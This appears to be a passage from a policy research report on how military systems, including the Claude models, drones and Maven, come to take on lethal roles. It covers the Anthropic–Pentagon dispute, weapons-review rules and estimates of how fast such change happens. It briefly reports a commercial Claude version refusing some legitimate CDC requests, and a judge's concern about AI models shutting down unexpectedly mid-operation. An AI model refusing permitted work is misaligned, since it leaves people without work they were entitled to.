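American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That July the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts of the same size, according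 to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Claude is a marginal case for the count, like the Predator and Maven. Most people knew it as a chatbot for writing and coding, but the usage policy for its military customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic also listed "operational planning" among Claude's military uses. The company ruled out particular uses but never promised that Claude would play no part in applying force.

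In January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation, not just to prepare for it (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*). Cuba and Venezuela said dozens of their soldiers and security personnel died. Axios could not confirm what Claude did, though the military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence. Its role was lethal if it helped to locate guards for an attack, but not if it only translated documents.

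Evidence from the war with Iran is more specific, but accounts conflict. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" and to assess intelligence and simulate battles. Defense One describes Claude as an optional addition to Maven that coordinates other software and makes the system easier to use. By that account, Claude did not recommend targets itself.

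Defense One's description fits Maven's history better, since Maven could already combine data and assess damage before language models arrived. But if officers used Claude to search and compare possible targets, it helped them choose, even if another program had first detected each one. The Iran war is therefore the first well-supported case of Claude in targeting support, though the Maduro raid may be an earlier one.

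### The two limits Anthropic wanted

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial AI. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include a similar clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

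Pentagon policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A system that suggests targets for a person to approve does not fit that definition. Neither of Anthropic's limits would therefore have kept Claude out of targeting support, and they would have done little for an employee who wanted no part in any killing. A source told Axios that the company was confident the military had always followed its policy.

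Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be trusted with lethal decisions, because a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. It also argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI could learn from huge amounts of data about Americans. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says the Pentagon had accepted these restrictions for more than a year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

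The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not have a veto. It also worried that a disagreement with Anthropic could affect operations under way, because at the time of the raid Claude was the only model from a leading AI company available on classified systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that the officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in approving operations.

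The Maduro raid worsened the disagreement. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used Claude in the raid, which suggested that the company might disapprove. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or discussing them with its partners beyond routine technical matters. The court record contains a report that an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking with a software vendor, had questioned a use of Claude, but it does not show whether the concern was ethical or technical. Neither side disputes that Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

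The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Congressional Research Service found no public sign of Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon. If this picture is accurate, the limits would have changed little at first, and the two sides were arguing about who would decide on such uses later. "Lawful use" would leave that decision to the Pentagon, whose policy does not ban autonomous weapons.

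The limits would also have been hard to enforce. Claude ran on classified systems where Anthropic could not see the military's requests, change the model or switch it off, so Anthropic had little more control than a robot maker has after a sale. This weakens the concern that Anthropic could sabotage an operation, but it also means the limits depended almost entirely on the military's willingness to follow them.

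### The designation and the court rulings

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, excluding it from defence work, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some others. The strikes on Iran began hours later, while Claude was still in use.

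Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

In one of the cases, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the designation while the case continued. In its *Order* (2026), the court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer lasting financial harm, but gave more weight to the burden of making the military keep an unwanted supplier during a war.

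In the other case, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had no good evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Her ruling also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic.

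On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation it was reviewing by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

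The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. Lin mainly considered whether Anthropic could or would interfere with a model after delivering it, while Katsas was concerned that restrictions might make a model fail even if nobody interfered. In a small example of such a failure, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in 2025, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. The military used a different version and tested each model before deployment, which should have reduced this risk but could not rule it out.

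The military kept using language models in its operations after the dispute. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the transition was complete and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven's users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said that they liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster. He also called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. Google's departure from Maven had delayed the project in 2018, but by 2026 several capable suppliers were ready to take over.

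### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

Two of the other large AI companies had already loosened their rules. In January 2024 OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, but kept its ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. It said some national security work, such as improving cybersecurity, fitted its mission. In December 2024 it agreed to help Anduril, a weapons company, improve defences against drones.

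In February 2025 Google removed its pledge, dating from the Maven protests, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Two of its senior executives argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

These two changes don't prove that any particular product took on a lethal role, but each removed a promise that outsiders could have cited in objecting if one did. Anyone who checks a supplier's conduct only against its current policy would miss the removal, so it is worth keeping a copy of the policy that was in force when the work began.

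In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian and two Israeli news outlets had reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped to prepare air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft investigated and found support for parts of the report. It disabled the services under its rule against mass surveillance of civilians, but continued some of its work for the Israeli military.

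Microsoft could do this because it ran the servers, an advantage that Anthropic lacked on the Pentagon's classified systems. But Microsoft said it did not look at its customers' data, so it depended on journalists to discover the problem. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article, so the surveillance probably continued without Microsoft.

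### How long it took

The intervals below run from the first known military access to the first reported lethal support.

| Model | First known access | First reported lethal support | Interval | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2024 | Maduro raid, January 2026 | 1 to 2 years | Claude's role in the raid is unknown |
| Claude | 2024 | Iran strikes, from 28 February 2026 | 14 to 26 months | Accounts of its role differ |
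| ChatGPT and Grok | Contracts in July 2025 | In use on Maven by September 2026 | Up to about 14 months | Maven also does supply and budget work |
| Google's Gemini | Contract in July 2025 | None established | – | Classified uses may be secret |

Even the longest of these intervals is much shorter than Maven's four and a half years from its first use in Somalia to strikes in Ukraine. One reason is that Maven's engineers had already spent years connecting sensors, maps and weapons, so a language model could be added to a working targeting system.

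The true intervals may be even shorter. The appeals court wrote that the Pentagon began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, but the court did not describe the operations. If any of them involved choosing targets, Claude took on a lethal role within months of its arrival, before the $200 million agreement and the public argument about its limits.

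## Which institutional features predicted or prevented the change?

The best predictor in these cases is a senior commander who wanted the change and could order and fund it alone, though no single feature separates the programmes that became lethal from those that didn't. Votes, treaties and export controls usually delayed arming without stopping it. Formal reviews of new weapons mostly don't cover software that recommends targets, and since January 2026 the Pentagon has been removing some of the other checks.

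The first five features in the table should speed drift, and the last six should slow it. The table pairs each feature with a case that fit this expectation and a case that contradicted it.

| Feature | Case that fits, with timing | Case that went the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Room for a weapon | Predator: missile strike about 6 years after first deployment | Global Hawk: could carry 3,000 pounds, never armed |
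| Urgent need to hit fleeting targets | Predator: about 15 months from order to first strike | Germany: no missiles until 2022, despite the 2019 rocket attack at Kunduz |
| Senior sponsor | Predator: live missile test 8 months after General Jumper's order | Belgium: governments refused the general staff for about 6 years |
| Fast procurement office | Predator: laser ordered and used in a strike within 49 days | Firebee: same office, but the armed version never entered service |
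| Control by operators | Maven: about 2 years from an Army corps' tests to strikes in Ukraine | Predator: a combat command removed its lasers after Kosovo |
| Required vote | Germany: 8 years from first debate to approval of missiles | Netherlands: the ministry told parliament in 2023 and went ahead |
| Treaty or medical law | US Army medical helicopters: no mounted guns | British medical Chinooks: guns, but no red cross |
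| Export consent | Italy: about 3 years' wait | Britain: approval in 2007, first strike in 2008 |
| Supplier terms | Maven: probably slower after Google left | Claude: reported in targeting support within about 2 years |
| Weapons review | No refusal on the public record | Britain and France: both must review new weapons, and both armed their Reapers |
| Testing and safety rules | SWORDS: sent to Iraq in 2007, never fired | Maven: fielded within 8 months, before it worked reliably |

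### What sped the change up

Four of the first five rows depend on the Predator, which had all of those advantages at once, so we can't tell from it which ones mattered. Programmes that had only some of them are more useful for that. The Firebee had a war under way, a tested weapon and the same procurement office as the Predator, and SWORDS had an urgent request behind it, but neither had a sponsor like Jumper.

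Senior advocates of armed drones also needed the authority to act. The Belgian general staff and the German defence ministry argued for armed drones, but other politicians had the power to decide. Representative Weldon had proposed an armed drone four years before Jumper, but only Jumper could order the work and find the money for it. This pattern may look stronger than it was, because historians write more about sponsors whose ideas worked.

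The capacity to carry a weapon is closer to a precondition for arming a system than a cause of it, and a system can support targeting without it. Of the 22 types in the 2005 roster of American drones, eight could carry at least 200 pounds. The services later armed two of those eight and none of the other 14. This is only weak statistical evidence that carrying capacity matters, because if it made no difference, there would still be about a 12% chance (8/22 × 7/21) that both armed types would be among those eight.

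Urgency mattered most where no other weapon was nearby, which was true of the Predator over Afghanistan but not of SWORDS in Iraq. The European drone buyers are an exception, since they owned fighter jets and most still decided to arm their drones.

Drift might also come sooner when a system is controlled by operators, who plan and carry out attacks, rather than by analysts, who interpret its pictures. Maven fits this pattern, but the Predator's history is mixed. A combat command removed the lasers, while some of the missile's keenest advocates worked at the CIA, an intelligence agency.

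### Two theories of military innovation

In *Winning the Next War* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Rosen argued that armed forces change in peacetime when respected senior officers back a new way of fighting and create a career path for the younger officers who practise it. In one of his examples, the US Navy adopted aircraft carriers with the backing of Admiral William Moffett, who made sure that aviators could rise to command. In Rosen's account, civilians and lone mavericks rarely bring about such change because they can't promote officers.

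Jumper's success and Weldon's failure fit Rosen's theory well, but the speed of the change does not, since Rosen expected such changes to take about a generation. This one was probably faster because putting a missile on a drone did not require a new kind of general. The theory is better suited to what came later, when the Air Force had to find a permanent place for drone crews in a service led by pilots.

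The Pentagon is now trying to put its scattered drone projects under a single four-star headquarters by October 2027, a one-year effort described in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The effort's leaders report directly to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Their schedule included instructions to the services on robotics career fields by 4 December 2026, which is the decisive step in Rosen's theory. They want Congress to grant the command "service-like authorities", but wrote that Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if it doesn't. The command is openly for fighting, so it can't itself drift from non-lethal to lethal use, but any unarmed drones it takes over would gain a powerful sponsor and a fast-moving office at the same time.

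Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how quickly an innovation spreads between countries depends on how much it costs and how far a military must reorganise to use it. Commercial technology lowers the cost, so consumer drones and language models should spread fast, and they did. Maven was cheap by military standards but changed how targeting staffs worked, and its founders met years of resistance, as the theory would predict.

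The theory explains the European buyers less well. Arming a Reaper cost them little relative to their budgets and required no great reorganisation, yet most waited years. They lacked political consent, which Horowitz's two factors don't measure. Neither he nor Rosen set out to explain when governments break a promise of restraint.

### What slowed it down

Required votes caused some of the longest delays. They gave a reluctant party a chance to refuse, so the delay lasted only as long as the party stayed reluctant. The SPD, for example, blocked German missiles in 2020 but accepted them, with conditions, a year later.

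Medical law had a more lasting effect, but only on forces such as the US Army that thought its protection worth keeping.

American export refusals kept particular American drones unarmed but did not stop the buyers from getting armed drones. By the late 2010s, all four countries that the United States had turned down, including Turkey, had built their own or bought them from China. Supplier terms have the same weakness when other suppliers are ready to step in, as they were when the Pentagon replaced Claude.

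Doubts about safety stopped SWORDS from firing, but the Predator and Maven were used in war despite poor reliability. Perhaps this was because only SWORDS would have fired from right beside American soldiers, who could have been hurt if it failed.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and the other six European drone buyers are parties. The United States and Israel are not, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own rules.

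If a party to the protocol decided to put laser-guided missiles on its reconnaissance drones, its lawyers would ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether operators can aim it at a particular military target, and whether any treaty bans it. An accurate missile with an ordinary warhead would usually pass. The government's earlier promise to keep the drone unarmed would be irrelevant to the legal question.

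Article 36 also leaves each state to review its own weapons. The state does not have to publish the result, and few of the roughly 170 parties are publicly known to have a standing procedure. A review may still change a weapon's design or limit its use, but outsiders would seldom find out.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The American rules on autonomy apply to a narrower set of changes. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons (those that can select and attack targets unaided) before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, along with the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

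Senior officials check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", that the system will stop or ask for instructions if it can't complete an attack as intended, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those already approved. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

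The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber tools, munitions that an operator guides by laser, or systems that are not weapons. It also does not require senior review for semi-autonomous weapons, which only attack targets an operator has selected, or for some supervised defences against incoming missiles.

The table applies both sets of rules to changes like those in the earlier cases.

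| Change | Article 36 review, for a party | US senior review, 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| A crew-guided missile goes onto a surveillance drone | Yes, if the weapon is new to that state | No |
| An unarmed robot gets a gun that an operator aims and fires | Probably | No |
| The same robot gets software that selects and fires at targets alone | Yes | Yes, twice |
| An approved autonomous weapon gets a very different set of targets | Probably | Yes, twice |
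| Software starts recommending targets for a person to approve | Disputed | No |
| Commanders start using existing drone video to guide bombs | Probably not | No |

Under these rules, the Pentagon could arm another Predator today without the directive's senior review. The drafters were worried about machines that choose their own targets, so the review they designed would not cover most of the changes in this report.

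The 2023 text mildly revised a 2012 directive. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. Horowitz, by then a Pentagon official, had told the outlet beforehand that the directive's "fundamental approach" was sound. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the risks.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. That deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

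### Why targeting software can miss both reviews

Software such as Maven can avoid the American senior review in two ways. If officials classify it as an intelligence or planning system, it isn't a weapon system and the directive doesn't apply. If they classify it as part of a weapon system, it will probably count as semi-autonomous, because the definition includes software that points out potential targets to operators and ranks selected ones. The second classification would at least require testing and a legal review.

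Everything then depends on the operator's choice of target, even if the operator only clicks "accept". The directive's general requirement for appropriate human judgement might rule out careless clicking, but the directive sets no minimum time or standard for checking.

Article 36 applies less clearly to decision-support software, which may not count as a "means or method of warfare". A program that determines what commanders see first arguably changes how they fight, which would make it a new method. The opposing argument is that a recommendation injures nobody, and that armies have never submitted their maps or binoculars for weapons review. The case for review is stronger for a system like Maven, which also recommends aircraft and munitions, than for a chatbot that summarises reports.

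CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that officials still read the directive as if autonomy belonged to the drone or missile, when the important choices increasingly happen in the software that directs them. It proposes that the directive cover any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would cover a fully automated version of Maven. On a strict reading, it would not cover the present version, because a person approves each strike, but CSIS also wants to include any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill".

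Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) finds a similar gap for AI agents that propose courses of action. It also shows that the existing boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is unclear. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks. If the tanks have scattered by the time a swarm of drones arrives 20 minutes later, it is uncertain whether the drones may hunt them individually and still count as semi-autonomous.

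### The January 2026 AI strategy

Hegseth set out the Pentagon's current approach in a memo on 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). The memo launched seven projects, from office assistants to AI agents for "kill chain execution". Hegseth ordered that the data, models and computing behind them be available across the department, so work on an office project may also help a targeting one.

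Two of his orders weaken checks described above. One gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under this clause, a supplier can't limit its model to non-lethal work, and the military can move the model from paperwork to targeting without renegotiating. This demand was central to the Anthropic dispute. In June, Trump's memorandum went further and directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on. It also told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

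The other order created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not written into law, which excludes treaties and acts of Congress. Hegseth named testing, certification, contracting and permission to run software on military networks among the obstacles. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, so the board may be able to waive its senior review, even though the directive gives that power to the deputy secretary. There is no public evidence that the board has tried to do so.

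Supporters argue that rules carry risks too. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't behave quite as intended. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called delays in testing and contracting "operational risks". CSIS points out that Russia is already learning from highly autonomous drones in Ukraine, and that the United States can't match this by deliberating. It recommends experiments in American training exercises, which would provide experience without testing on real enemies or civilians. In his memorandum, Trump also objects to dependence on single suppliers, a problem the Claude dispute made plain.

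*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on procurement law, objects that the strategy makes oversight a negotiable exception rather than a baseline. It argues that the "any lawful use" clause moves responsibility for managing risk from suppliers to the government just as retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking its contracting staff. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticises the strategy for omitting the department's own AI ethics principles. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's advice to contractors, warns of tension with common commercial safety rules and suggests that companies may need separate products for the military.

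The staffing objection is the hardest to answer, because waiving a test wisely requires someone who understands what it would have shown. SWORDS is also a warning by the strategy's own standards, since the Army rushed it and soldiers got no useful weapon from it. However, some barriers are only paperwork, and removing those would not reduce safety.

Congress may put part of the old system outside the board's control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the directive's review a legal requirement. The bill would also require records of how systems select targets and a database of failures and near misses. It would ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets. The office that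 would test these systems faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, so most of the new duties might not be carried out.

### The UN decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to hold more talks, aiming to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. According to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be legally binding, and one diplomat who favoured new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse".

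Experts had already held talks for three years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In September the experts adopted a final report that Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described as significantly watered down, though a record number of states supported negotiating binding rules.

Even a binding agreement might not cover most of the cases here. The provisional definition in the *Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's working draft, applies to systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. It excludes remotely flown drones with missiles and software that recommends a target to a person.

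### Do rules only delay the change?

Rules seem to delay drift but not prevent it. The treaty review delayed the armed Predator by 66 days. Italy waited three years for American consent, and the German parliament held up the Heron TP for longer, yet each government eventually approved the weapons.

These cases may understate the effect of strong rules, because they all began with someone proposing a weapon. A strong rule may discourage people from proposing one at all, which leaves no record of the restraint. Suppose that without a rule, officials would propose arming 40 of 100 similar programmes and get approval for all 40. With the rule, they propose arming only 10 and get approval for 8. The rule has reduced the number of armed programmes by 80%, from 40 to 8, but a historian who studied only the 10 proposals would conclude that it stopped 20% of them.

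The numbers are invented, and the argument can be abused, because someone could credit any rule with stopping proposals that nobody meant to make. To test it, researchers need to compare similar machines under different rules. American rescue helicopters in Afghanistan come close to such a comparison. The Army's displayed the red cross and had no mounted guns, while the Air Force's had mounted guns and no red cross. This suggests that medical law does more than delay the change. But the two services had different missions, and each chose whether to use the emblem, so some of the difference may reflect what they already preferred.

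The same problem affects parliamentary votes. Countries that are reluctant to arm drones are more likely to require them, which makes the requirement look more effective than it is. Belgium refused to arm its drones for six years without a special law, and a change of government ended the refusal.

A long enough delay can also have the same effect as a ban for a particular aircraft. Germany's parliament began debating armed drones in 2014, while the Heron 1 was flying over Afghanistan, and the aircraft was still unarmed when the mission there ended in 2021. Parliament later voted for missiles, but those were for the Heron 1's successor.

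## How often and how fast does the change happen, in numbers?

All seven European drone buyers have now decided to arm their aircraft, though only two of the seven are known to have fired on anyone. American forces armed two of the 22 drone types that were flying without weapons in 2005. None of the Joint AI Center's four original projects is known to have moved into targeting. These counts support estimates of what share of programmes become lethal and how quickly, but each group is small, so the margins of error are wide.

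### Dates for the European buyers

As of August 2023, Spain had not confirmed a decision to arm its drones. On 14 November its cabinet approved a contract worth about €13.4 million to buy Hellfire missiles and fit them to the drones, according to *Spanish Government Authorizes Weapon Integration for Air Force Drones* (2023).

Several sources give no month, so the table uses whole calendar years, and each interval could be off by up to a year. Each interval starts with the contract or, for Spain, with the government's approval of the purchase in November 2015.

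| Buyer | Contract | Decision to arm | Years to decision | First strike | Years to strike, or to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2006 | 2008 | 2 | 2008 | 2 |
| France | 2013 | 2017 | 4 | 2019 | 6 |
| Germany | 2018 | 2022 | 4 | None reported | 8 |
| Netherlands | 2018 | 2023 | 5 | None reported | 8 |
| Belgium | 2019 | 2025 | 6 | None reported | 7 |
| Spain | 2015 | 2023 | 8 | None reported | 11 |
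| Italy | 2008 | 2021 | 13 | None reported | 18 |
| Total | | | 42 | | 60 |

Britain probably decided to arm its Reapers slightly later than the American approval of 2007 suggests. FlightGlobal dates the British contract to around October 2006. In November 2007, General Atomics' *Reaper Takes to the Air* (2007) still described the aircraft as unarmed and the defence ministry as "investigating arming options". A British Reaper first fired a weapon at the end of May 2008, according to Drone Wars UK, so Britain had decided by then.

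Italy's change is the hardest to put a date on. Italy asked for American consent in 2012 and got it in 2015, but then reportedly chose not to buy the weapons, according to The Aviationist's *First Photos of Italian MQ-9 Block 5 Predator B Emerge* (2024). The table therefore uses 2021, when Italy announced funding. The government did not send parliament a formal programme to acquire an "engagement capacity" until July 2022, and using that date would add another year.

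### Estimating a share from a few cases

The simplest estimate of the share of programmes that drift is the number that drifted, *k*, divided by the number in the group, *n*. For the European decisions this gives 7 ÷ 7, or 100%, but seven cases are too few to establish that no similar buyer could ever refuse.

A common remedy is to start with a prior, which is an assumption about the share before seeing any cases. The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, has the same effect as adding half a case that drifted and half a case that did not:

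estimated share = (k + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1)

For the European decisions, the formula gives 7.5 ÷ 8, or 94%. With no cases it gives 50%, and with hundreds of cases the extra halves barely change the result. If Spain were still undecided, the count would be 6 of 7 and the estimate 81%, so one cabinet decision raised the estimate by 13 percentage points.

The same prior also gives a 95% interval, a range that contains the true share with 95% probability if the assumptions hold. One assumption is that the cases are independent. The European buyers clearly are not, so the intervals below are too narrow.

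| Stage reached by European buyers | Count | Estimated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to arm | 7 of 7 | 94% | 71% to 100% |
| Working armed drone | 3 of 7 | 44% | 14% to 77% |
| Strike | 2 of 7 | 31% | 6% to 65% |

The middle row counts Britain, France and Italy. Italy is included because of the American sales notice of 2024, but €109 million of the €152 million it had set aside for the first phase of arming its drones was still unused in December 2025, according to the Italian Senate's *Programma pluriennale di A/R n. SMD 04/2025* (2025). Without Italy, the row would match the one for strikes.

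The estimate could also rise soon. The Dutch have flown with practice munitions, and Belgian Wings' *Belgian MQ-9B Drones to be armed with European Brimstone Missiles* (2026) reports that Belgium's defence minister promised Brimstone missiles "within a few months" in July 2026. If both countries finish arming their drones, the count becomes 5 of 7 and the estimate rises to 69%.

How soon a country uses the weapon after getting it depends heavily on whether the country is fighting. France began dropping test bombs from its Reapers in Africa on 15 December 2019, according to Janes (2019), and carried out its first strike in Mali six days later. Italy has reported no strike in the two years since the American notice. The share of the seven countries that have carried out strikes therefore partly reflects how many were fighting a war in which they could use the weapon.

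### American drone types and the Joint AI Center

The same formula gives much lower figures for the American drones.

| Group and event | Count | Estimated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| American types later armed | 2 of 22 | 11% | 2% to 26% |
| Only those able to carry 200 pounds | 2 of 8 | 28% | 6% to 59% |
| American types that took on any lethal role, firm evidence only | 4 of 17 | 25% | 9% to 47% |
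| The same, if all eight doubtful types supplied targets | 12 of 17 | 69% | 47% to 88% |
| Joint AI Center projects that moved into targeting | 0 of 4 | 10% | 0% to 44% |

The rows with 17 types exclude those the services intended for weapons or targeting from the start. The American estimate rises from 11% under the narrowest definition to 69% under the widest, a far larger change than any choice of statistical method would make.

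The 10% estimate for the AI projects comes almost entirely from the prior, because four projects with no known change are consistent with a true share of either zero or 40%.

The European buyers and the American types almost certainly do not share one underlying rate of drift. If they did, and 9 of their 29 cases drifted, the chance that all seven Europeans would be among the nine is about 1 in 43,000. For this reason, the groups should not be pooled into a single estimate, which would be 28%, based on 9 drifted programmes out of 33.

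The groups also count different things, since each European case is one country's decision about an aircraft that could already carry missiles, while each American case is a type of drone, and many of those types are too small for a missile. Counting by type would reduce the seven European purchases to three (the Reaper, the SkyGuardian and the Heron TP), and the American roster already lists the Reaper as armed from the start. A pooled rate of 28% would not describe either a country buying a large drone or a service buying a small one. Pooling makes sense only if someone can argue that the programmes being forecast resemble all the groups about equally.

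### The rate per year

A share says nothing about time. Seven decisions within two years would be very different from seven decisions within thirty, though both would count as 7 of 7. The hazard rate takes time into account by dividing the number of events by the total years at risk, meaning the years in which a programme could still have drifted but hadn't yet:

rate = events ÷ years at risk

The seven European buyers spent 42 years undecided between them, so the rate was 7 ÷ 42, or about 0.17 decisions per buyer-year. If the rate stays constant, the chance of a decision within *t* years is:

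chance within t years = 1 − exp(−rate × t)

Here exp(x) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The earlier example of targets driving away before a missile arrives used the same calculation. The chance is 1 − exp(−0.83), or 57%, over five years and 81% over ten. Multiplying the yearly rate by five would give 83%, which is too high because a buyer that has already decided can't decide again.

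| Stage | Events and years at risk | Rate per year | Chance within five years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to arm | 7 in 42 | 0.17 | 57% | 31% to 81% |
| Working armed drone | 3 in 58 | 0.05 | 23% | 7% to 50% |
| Strike | 2 in 60 | 0.03 | 15% | 3% to 41% |

The formula fits the decisions well on one test, since four of the seven buyers (57%) decided within five years. But the rate of decisions rose fivefold, from 0.07 per buyer-year up to the end of 2020 (two decisions in 28 buyer-years) to 0.36 from 2021 (five in 14).

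A forecaster using the earlier rate would have given each of the five undecided buyers a 30% chance of deciding by the end of 2025, but all five did. If their decisions had been independent and the rate had been right, the odds against that would have been about 400 to 1. Some of the error was chance, because the rate was estimated from only two events. The rest probably came from causes the buyers shared, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the example of allies who had already armed their drones.

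The split at 2020 is convenient for showing the change, and anyone who looks for a break after seeing the data will usually find one. Still, if the rate were constant, the chance of five or more of the seven decisions falling in the last third of the buyer-years would be only about 5%.

Rates for the other groups are much less informative. The American roster doesn't list how long each type stayed in service. If the 22 types averaged ten years each (an invented figure), two armings in 220 years of combined service would be a rate of 0.009 per type per year, or about a 4% chance that a given type is armed within five years.

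None of the four AI projects drifted in a combined 4.7 years, so the simple estimate of their drift rate is zero. The upper end of the 95% interval is 0.54 a year, which would mean a 93% chance of drift within five years.

### Programmes that have not drifted yet

Germany has not carried out a drone strike in the eight years since its contract, but it still might, which makes it a censored case. Counting it as a country that will never strike would make drift look too rare, while excluding cases like Germany would make drift look too common because only the countries that struck would remain.

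The hazard rate avoids both mistakes by adding Germany's eight years to the total without adding an event. The Kaplan–Meier method also avoids them, but doesn't assume that the rate is constant. For each year in which at least one programme drifted, it takes the share of programmes still under observation that did not drift, then multiplies those shares together.

The European decisions are a good example. By the end of 2020, only Britain and France had decided, so the other five countries were censored: Belgium after one year, Germany and the Netherlands after two, Spain after five and Italy after twelve.

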